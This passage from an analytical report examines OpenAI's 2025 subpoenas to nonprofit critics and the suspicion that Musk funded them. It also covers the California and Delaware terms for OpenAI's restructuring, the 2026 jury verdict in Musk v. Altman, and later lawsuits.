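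Achiam compared the episode to the 2024 scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, which he considered OpenAI's most significant crisis. He concluded from that scandal that the company could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy". He wrote that dangerous uses of power result from many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges, and he did not accuse his colleagues of planning to frighten anyone.

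Achiam's criticism is more persuasive than a campaigner's because he believed in the company and, as a serving executive, had something to lose. His post is good evidence of how bad the subpoenas looked to someone sympathetic to OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence of why OpenAI sent them, because he did not claim to know how the lawyers had chosen the recipients or written the requests.

The journalist Timothy Lee wrote that OpenAI was using "scorched-earth legal tactics against nonprofits". Richard Ngo, one of the twelve former employees who had tried to file a brief against the restructuring, called this "extremely hyperbolic", though he had no obvious reason to defend the company. Ngo was right about the phrase. OpenAI let the matter drop when Encode refused to produce documents, and a company pursuing a scorched-earth strategy would have taken Encode to court. Lee answered that he had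 covered cases like this for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. The subpoenas could easily have been both very unusual and far short of the worst OpenAI could have done.

### Was there reason to suspect Musk's money?

Kwon treated a safety group's support for Musk's case as a sign that something odd was going on. That inference works only if such groups would otherwise have been unlikely to oppose the restructuring, but Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, told him that most of the AI safety community was sceptical of it. The San Francisco Foundation had a different reason to care, since it funds charities across the Bay Area and would naturally take an interest in one of OpenAI's size in its own city. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, described OpenAI as "effectively one of the largest nonprofit entities in history", according to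 NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

Musk's side encouraged OpenAI's suspicion. Fidelity reported that in April 2025 his lawyer pointed out that a coalition of labour and charitable organisations had joined Musk in opposing the change. The following month, OpenAI told California's attorney general that Musk was litigating some of the same legal arguments as the coalition's petition. But this overlap is weak evidence that Musk and the coalition shared funding, because everyone who opposed the restructuring was reading the same founding documents and charity law.

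The evidence about money varies a lot from group to group.

| Group | Reasons to suspect Musk's involvement | Reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Supported part of his request for an injunction; has not named all its donors | Says it has never taken his money or spoken to him; began in 2020, before he founded xAI; has criticised him |
| The Midas Project | Campaigned against the restructuring | Says it has never taken his money; income under $75,000 the year before; has criticised him |
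| Future of Life Institute | He gave it $10 million in 2015 and backed its 2023 call for a pause in AI development | A gift for research is not payment for a campaign against OpenAI |
| San Francisco Foundation | Its coalition used his bid to help value OpenAI's charitable assets | Told OpenAI months before the subpoena that it had no relationship with him |
| Ekō | Ran a petition against the restructuring | Has criticised him |
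| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Helped to write the Not For Private Gain letters | The Not For Private Gain group says it took none of his money; has criticised him |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | New; named only two funders; sponsored AB 501 | Says he is not a funder |

OpenAI had the clearest reason to subpoena the Future of Life Institute. Musk had donated to the institute, and OpenAI alleged in its counterclaims that his support for a moratorium on advanced AI in 2023 was part of his harassment campaign. The institute had organised the open letter calling for that moratorium, so it probably had relevant documents about his role. These reasons did not apply to Ekō or The Midas Project.

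Denials by themselves prove little, since a group that had taken secret money would deny it too. Johnston's denial is easier to believe because his group had so little money. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," he said. The policy researcher Samuel Hammond was amused that anyone would suspect Musk of funding AI safety nonprofits, because Musk's foundation was "notoriously tightfisted". Hammond overstated his point, given Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute, but Musk was not known as a regular donor to small watchdogs.

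The 2026 verdict that ended Musk's $150 billion case against OpenAI (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*) does not help answer this question. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not have to decide who had paid OpenAI's critics. When Kwon defended the subpoenas in October 2025, he wrote that OpenAI was "still curious to know" whether Encode was working with a competitor, which suggests that OpenAI had no proof at that point.

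OpenAI therefore had good reason to ask the Future of Life Institute and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity about Musk, but only a weak reason to ask Encode. It had little reason to ask the other four groups beyond their opposition to the restructuring.

### Did the requests fit their stated purpose?

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know about Musk, and also whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He added that OpenAI had been asking for some time who was funding Encode's work on both the lawsuit and SB 53.

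The broad requests fit these wider aims fairly well, but only the question about Musk clearly belonged in *Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI was using a lawsuit about its founding to ask who paid for lobbying on a state safety bill, which was a political question.

Kwon's point about negotiation explains why a lawyer would write "all documents", but not why the lawyer would choose SB 53 as a subject. He also suggested that groups could say they had nothing, but an organisation that had worked on SB 53 obviously had documents about it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom thezvi describes as no friend to AI safety advocates, read the list Kwon had published and told him it did not seem to support his claims.

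OpenAI left SB 53 out of Johnston's subpoena, which is some evidence that it was not mainly trying to defeat the bill. But it asked him for everything he had about OpenAI's governance, even though he had filed nothing in the lawsuit.

### SB 53 and the timing

Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, while *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* says the company publicly fought the bill. Both descriptions depend partly on what counts as opposition. The proposal to Governor Gavin Newsom's office that Goldman describes would have kept the bill but changed it greatly by letting federal or international commitments count as compliance.

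As evidence of OpenAI's good faith on regulation, Kwon wrote that the company had been among the first to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI, and that it let American and British government institutes test its models. OpenAI wanted California to accept these kinds of commitments as compliance with SB 53. If the state had agreed, OpenAI could probably have satisfied much of the bill without doing anything new.

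Calvin said the proposal would waive every requirement for any company that did "any evaluation work with the federal government". That was an overstatement, since Goldman describes the condition as a signed safety agreement, but Calvin was right that the proposal could have seriously weakened the bill. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said openly that the company preferred a single federal approach to "a patchwork of state laws".

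Kwon also noted that OpenAI had told its staff they were free to support SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, even if they disagreed with the company. This is to OpenAI's credit, but tolerating disagreement among employees is different from demanding an outside lobbyist's correspondence. Encode had helped draft SB 53, according to The Decoder, so OpenAI was asking for the private messages of an opponent in an ongoing negotiation.

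The timing of the subpoenas is weaker evidence of intimidation than the critics suggested. The attorneys general reviewed the restructuring for about a year, and legislators debated SB 53 for much of 2025, so almost any subpoena OpenAI sent that summer would have arrived during both the review and the debate. The lawsuit also had its own schedule, and discovery had closed by 10 October.

Some of OpenAI's other requests also don't fit the theory that it wanted to influence the vote on SB 53. It had tried to subpoena the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity by early July, a month before it served Calvin and three months after AB 501 became a bill about aircraft. It asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before. OpenAI had no upcoming vote to influence on either bill. These requests look more like an attempt to learn who was organising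 against the company and how.

The open letter of 4 August is more telling. OpenAI served Calvin within days of the letter's publication, and one of the requests already mentioned it, so someone on OpenAI's side was following the campaign closely. But OpenAI asked only about Musk's involvement in the letter, which is consistent with Kwon's explanation.

### Was this ordinary practice?

Kwon called the subpoena to Encode "a routine step in litigation". Subpoenas to outsiders are generally routine. Page replied that nonprofits file amicus briefs on public policy all the time, and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" for a party to subpoena them for doing so. Lee reached a similar view from 20 years of reporting. Neither Page nor Lee had counted cases, and courts had already approved demands on campaign groups in the litigation over Proposition 8. But those groups had campaigned on the ballot measure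 that was before the court, whereas SB 53 had almost nothing to do with Musk's lawsuit.

Grimmelmann compared the subpoenas to Musk's lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticised X, his social media company. OpenAI had itself complained of similar tactics in its counterclaims against Musk. It accused him of making a "pretextual" demand for its corporate records in 2023 and of designing every phase of his campaign to make OpenAI "divert resources, expend money, or both". Calvin and Johnston later made much the same accusations against OpenAI. The similarity does not make OpenAI's requests improper, but the counterclaims show that its lawyers understood how someone could use a demand for documents to harm an opponent.

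### Three explanations

If OpenAI wanted to pressure its critics, it would probably have subpoenaed groups that were causing it trouble, whether or not they had any connection with Musk. It would have asked for far more than it needed and lost interest once the critics had felt the pressure. Much of this happened. The recipients had little in common except their criticism of OpenAI, and Calvin says the company never replied to Encode's objection.

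The Tech Oversight Project, which co-published The OpenAI Files, had not reported a subpoena, and an organised attempt to punish critics would probably have included it. Some of Calvin's supporters also cited Lehane's reputation for aggressive politics. Calvin quoted someone who had worked with Lehane on an earlier campaign as saying that "the goal was intimidation", but that remark was about the earlier campaign and does not show that Lehane had any part in these subpoenas.

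OpenAI's lawyers and executives raised their suspicion of Musk consistently, in private as well as in public, as one would expect if the suspicion was sincere. O'Leary wrote to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity months before most of the subpoenas, and an OpenAI representative told nonprofits on a call that competitors were funding some of them. Most of the requests to Encode named Musk or his companies. OpenAI also pursued Meta hardest, and its evidence was best there.

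Sincere suspicion does not explain the request about SB 53 well, though. It should also have led OpenAI to press Encode for at least a sworn statement about Musk. OpenAI may have given up because time was running out and a magistrate judge had, in late August, restricted its discovery about the bid. Even so, Kwon complained publicly in October about unanswered questions, although OpenAI had made little visible effort to get them answered.

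Lee suggested a more mundane possibility, that OpenAI had hired lawyers who "use scorched-earth tactics all the time" and had not supervised them closely. This would explain why the subpoenas shared so much language. It also fits the suspicion of Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, that almost nobody at the company knew what was happening. Lee thought OpenAI would still be responsible for what its lawyers did.

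The details of the requests count against this explanation. The requests to Encode covered SB 53, and those to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology covered SB 1047 and AB 501, so someone involved knew something about what each group had lobbied for. O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Newsom, explained the subpoenas to the press, though she was not among the seven lawyers listed at the front of OpenAI's counterclaims. Her role suggests that the people handling the lawsuit were in touch with people who understood Sacramento politics.

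Executives who discovered that they had failed to supervise their lawyers would normally be embarrassed. After the scandal over the exit agreements, Altman apologised and OpenAI changed its documents. This time, Kwon published the requests and defended them. thezvi wrote that Kwon could have said the lawyers had overstepped, and that an apology from Altman would have about halved thezvi's worry.

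OpenAI probably started asking questions out of sincere suspicion. It had reason to distrust Musk, and its lawyers had been raising the subject since the spring. But the requests about SB 53 and OpenAI's governance suggest that someone also used the subpoenas to try to find out what the company's critics were planning. The two motives are compatible, since people who believe that their critics belong to a conspiracy are unlikely to worry much about inconveniencing them. The evidence does not prove that OpenAI's leaders set out to frighten anyone, but Kwon still defended the subpoenas as normal after the leaders knew how the recipients had experienced them.

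### The effect on critics

The subpoenas could frighten recipients whatever OpenAI intended. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, told Goldman that it was "terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company come after you". In an interview that Futurism reported in 2026, Johnston said it was "a bit scary" that such a valuable company had his address and had turned up with questions for him.

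Yet he was still giving interviews, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity became more ambitious. AB 501 had aimed only to prevent OpenAI's conversion. After OpenAI's subpoena and complaint, the coalition filed a California ballot initiative to create a board that could reverse nonprofit conversions dating back to January 2024, including OpenAI's, according to Ballotpedia.

Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no experience of political campaigns, filed two ballot initiatives on 1 December 2025, one of which would have created a commission with the power to license AI companies. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) reported that he dropped both after it emerged that he was the stepbrother of a senior Anthropic employee. Oldham said that he had written the measures himself, with legal help from chatbots, and that OpenAI had pressured him to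 withdraw them.

Discovery in Musk's lawsuit had closed before Oldham filed anything, so the subpoenas did not cause his withdrawal. But it suggests that an individual without an organisation or free lawyers may give up where Encode did not. His case also shows OpenAI's dilemma, because this time its critic did have a family connection to a competitor, even if it had nothing to do with his proposals.

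The subpoenas may have the greatest effect on nonprofits that never received one. The OpenAI nonprofit was one of three OpenAI entities that brought counterclaims against Musk, and since the restructuring it has become one of the richest charities in the world. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit and foundation leaders were uneasy about the OpenAI nonprofit in 2026. A small charity thinking of criticising OpenAI now has to consider that it could face a legal bill or lose a grant.

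## What became of the restructuring and the lawsuit

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, less than three weeks after Nathan Calvin of Encode publicly described his subpoena. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had agreed not to object in return for written promises about safety and the nonprofit's powers. Musk's lawsuit continued until May 2026, when a jury found that he had brought his main claims too late.

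### The terms of October 2025

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office signed with OpenAI contains the state's terms. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" with largely the same conditions.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares in the new public benefit corporation. As long as it keeps those shares, it alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. The corporation needs the nonprofit's written consent to change its mission or sell the company.

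Not For Private Gain found a gap in these powers. Under the corporation's founding certificate, other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The gap is fairly small for now. The nonprofit began with 26 per cent of the shares, so the others would have needed about nine-tenths of the remaining votes to dismiss a director it wanted to keep.

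A bigger weakness is that the two boards had almost the same members. Zico Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI had a year to add a second such director, and it promised the others annual training on their separate duties to each organisation. But nonprofit directors who objected to a decision of the corporation's board would mostly be objecting to a decision they had helped make.

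On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This rule is in the certificate, so OpenAI cannot drop it as easily as an ordinary company policy. On other matters, the directors can weigh the mission against profit. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, so directors may be free to consider shareholders' interests when OpenAI decides whether to oppose a bill like SB 53.

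The nonprofit also keeps the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop OpenAI from releasing a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He can attend the corporation's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors.

This is probably the nonprofit's most important power, but outsiders cannot tell exactly how far it extends. The memorandum defines the committee's authority partly by reference to a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI had not published. Not For Private Gain also doubted that part-time directors could supervise a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own.

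OpenAI must give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a reduction in its special rights or a move out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review any of these at the nonprofit's expense. Senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The corporation must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

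Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. Bonta relied on information from OpenAI, and the memorandum makes his consent conditional on that information being accurate. If OpenAI left out something important, he could argue that he is no longer bound by his promise not to object.

### What the nonprofit owns

The nonprofit's 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. Microsoft received a slightly larger stake, worth $135 billion, according to Obsolete. The nonprofit will also get more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many.

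By May 2026 the nonprofit owned "about a quarter" of the company, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) puts the stake at roughly $200 billion and the company at $852 billion, a share of between 23 and 24 per cent. Both numbers are approximate, but new investors have probably diluted the nonprofit's share a little.

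The nonprofit's stake was worth much more than the $30 billion that the press had reported in January 2025, mostly because OpenAI's value had risen. At the company's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, its 26 per cent stake would have been worth about $41 billion.

It is much harder to say whether the shares were a fair exchange for the profits above investors' caps. The nonprofit's direct stake in the old company was reportedly only about 2 per cent, so it will probably be better off with ordinary shares if OpenAI becomes a very successful business but never makes the enormous profits that AGI might bring. If OpenAI did build AGI and make such profits, the old arrangement would have been far more valuable. Obsolete applied estimates by the economist Anton Korinek to a future in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. The nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority of that under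 the caps, but would get roughly a quarter under the new terms, plus whatever the extra shares were worth.

Not For Private Gain also warned that the extra shares might make the nonprofit less willing to delay a risky model, because it would gain from fast growth.

### The demands and the results

The table compares the October terms with the demands of Not For Private Gain and the San Francisco Foundation's coalition. "Refused" means the terms did not include what a campaign asked for.

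| Demand | Campaign | Terms of October 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the restructuring | Both | Neither attorney general objected | Refused |
| Put the mission ahead of profit | Not For Private Gain | Only on safety and security | Partly met |
| Keep the nonprofit's power to manage the business | Not For Private Gain | It appoints directors and can block releases, but does not manage the business | Partly met |
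| Keep the attorneys general's power to enforce the mission | Not For Private Gain | They can enforce the agreements and the duties of the nonprofit's directors | Partly met |
| Have a majority of independent directors | Not For Private Gain | Yes, but the corporation's board decides who is independent | Met |
| Keep the promise to stop competing with a safer project | Not For Private Gain | The corporation adopts the Charter, but its certificate omits the promise | Partly met |
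| Keep the caps on investors' profits | Not For Private Gain | No caps | Refused |
| Give the nonprofit ownership of AGI | Not For Private Gain | No such right | Refused |
| Value the nonprofit's assets at $97.4 billion or more | Coalition | Shares worth about $130 billion | Met |
| Move the assets to independent charities | Coalition | The OpenAI Foundation keeps them | Refused |
| Publish the old operating agreement | Both | No such requirement | Refused |

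Two of these results were weaker than the table suggests. The corporation can call a director independent even if the director's other companies do business with OpenAI. Obsolete used the conflicts documented in The OpenAI Files to argue that Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo might not qualify as independent. Altman does not qualify because he is an employee. If the other three don't either, only four of the eight directors would be independent, which is not a majority.

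The coalition took its minimum of $97.4 billion from Musk's bid in February 2025, when OpenAI was worth much less. His offer equalled 62 per cent of the company at its $157 billion valuation, or 29 per cent at the $340 billion valuation then under discussion. The nonprofit's 26 per cent is smaller than either, though Musk was also offering to buy control, which the nonprofit partly kept.

### How the campaigners and OpenAI reacted

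Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, but still considered it contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Page Hedley, who helped write its letters, told Obsolete that the safety rule and the committee's power to halt releases were "silver linings". Todor Markov, the former employee who had attacked Altman's integrity in court, found the result better than he had expected. He noted that the nonprofit's directors still have a legal duty to the mission, and that the attorneys general can enforce this duty even if the same people sit on both boards.

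The coalition was much less satisfied. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the overlapping boards, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity said that nothing meaningful had changed and that the company still influenced the nonprofit that was supposed to oversee it. The coalition's petition had made the same complaint in April.

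Robert Weissman of Public Citizen made a similar point, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company. The Midas Project focused on the lost profits, writing that OpenAI might be "one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history" from the public's perspective, Obsolete reported.

Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control" and now had a direct path to major resources. Altman thanked both attorneys general and said he had told Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not threaten to leave California if the state sued. Obsolete contrasted this with a Wall Street Journal report that executives had discussed leaving if the restructuring failed. The memorandum commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors'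 legal duties.

### Who influenced the outcome

Bonta and Jennings had the most influence because they could ask a court to stop the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice and OpenAI both credit the two offices for the May 2025 revision, and Taylor acknowledged their role again after the restructuring, according to another Philadelphia Inquirer article (2025).

It is difficult to show that the campaigns caused the May revision. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, months before the coalition's first letter. The idea of giving the nonprofit special powers over the corporation also predates the petition and open letter of April 2025. Not For Private Gain pointed out in its statement that the Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI was considering such powers, possibly to fend off a takeover.

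Musk's bid for the nonprofit's assets may have helped to preserve nonprofit control, because it was the obvious takeover to worry about. His lawsuit probably added some pressure too, because the judge had warned in March that the public would have an interest in stopping a breach of trust. Neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general credited him, though OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted to.

OpenAI credited "civic leaders" for the revision, which is the best direct evidence that the campaigns had some effect. The evidence is weak, though, because OpenAI was trying to win over California's nonprofits at the time, and thanking them made the company look better than saying that two state officials had forced it to back down.

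There is a stronger case that Not For Private Gain influenced the final terms. Its follow-up letter in May had asked OpenAI to write the mission's priority into the corporation's certificate, and the attorneys general secured this for safety decisions. It had also campaigned to keep the Charter, which a lawyer in Jennings's office later called "one of the key concessions that we got", in a Financial Times interview that Not For Private Gain quoted.

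But the attorneys general had their own reasons to focus on safety. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions, and said they would enforce the company's duty to deploy AI safely. Neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's announcement mentions the campaigns. The campaigns' letters may well have given the attorneys general useful arguments and wording, but no official has publicly said that a particular term came from them.

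Investors had the most influence over the profit caps. SoftBank could have withheld much of its money if the restructuring failed, and Microsoft could have blocked the restructuring. In return for Microsoft's consent, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, Fortune (2025) reported. The attorneys general did not insist on keeping the caps. Jennings said she aimed to prioritise safety, keep the nonprofit in control and ensure it was treated fairly. MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025) describes Bonta's aims as protecting charitable assets, prioritising safety and keeping OpenAI in the state.

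Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist who opposed the restructuring, had argued that a cap of 100 times an investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise money. His argument is a good one for the first investors, though OpenAI gave later ones lower caps. The caps still seem to have been worth fighting over, because investors who thought OpenAI had no chance of reaching them would have had little reason to demand their removal.

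### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before it began, leaving only claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its conclusions.

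Musk wanted $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and an order undoing the for-profit structure, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury deliberated for less than two hours, and the judge was already hearing evidence on these remedies on 18 May when the clerk interrupted to say that the jury had finished.

The nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing. The limit for the trust claim was three years, and he had filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024. OpenAI argued that he had waited too long, since his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps.

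Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to decide this question herself because it depended on disputed facts. She accepted the jury's answer as the court's own and dismissed the claims the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

The jury did not decide whether a charitable trust existed or whether Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed it. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, replied that the decision was substantive because it meant Musk had saved up his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor. The verdict suggests that the jurors rejected Musk's account of when he had reason to sue, but it does not prove that he delayed in order to hurt a competitor or that OpenAI had kept its promises to the public.

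Critics who mainly cared about AI safety would have learned little from a ruling on the merits either. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing at length about whether AI is dangerous, and told them the trial was about an alleged breach of trust. She also found it ironic that Musk was warning about OpenAI's structure while building a for-profit AI company himself.

*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, concludes that private individuals are unreliable enforcers of a charity's purpose. Musk's case supports this, since he was one of the few people outside OpenAI who had any chance of suing over its restructuring, and he lost without getting an answer to the main question.

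### What remains of the lawsuit

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Swift (2026) reported on the day of the verdict that his lawyers were preparing the appeal, but no one has reported that they have filed it. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be hard to win, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Musk may also have to wait, because the losing side in a federal lawsuit normally can't appeal until the court has resolved every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them.

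Musk's antitrust claims were still unresolved in the summer of 2026. In July, Gonzalez Rogers issued an order that could lead the court to consider them, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026). Swift and Wilts doubted that the claims were strong. The judge had already been sceptical in March 2025, and after the trial she remarked that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry".

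Less is known about OpenAI's counterclaims, which had provided the main legal argument for subpoenaing the nonprofits. *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (Sophia, 2025) reports that the judge let the counterclaims proceed in August 2025, but coverage of the May 2026 verdict mentions no decision on them.

The jury also did not reach a defence that OpenAI had based on Musk's attempts to hire its staff for a rival business.

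### The attorneys general and a new lawsuit

Jennings warned OpenAI in October 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". No one has reported that she or Bonta has since sued to enforce the agreements.

Around the beginning of October 2026, the California attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents involving its AI models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The subpoena shows that the state has continued to scrutinise OpenAI's safety practices since the restructuring, though it does not mean that the state has found OpenAI at fault.

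Some nonprofits have stopped relying on the attorneys general. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, citing warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

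The groups are using California's laws against unfair business practices, which let private plaintiffs sue without the attorney general's permission. This avoids the rule that kept most critics of the restructuring out of court, but private plaintiffs must normally show that they have lost money or property. The groups are also asking for much more than the earlier campaigns did. OpenAI would struggle to portray this lawsuit as part of Musk's campaign against it, since Musk runs SpaceX.
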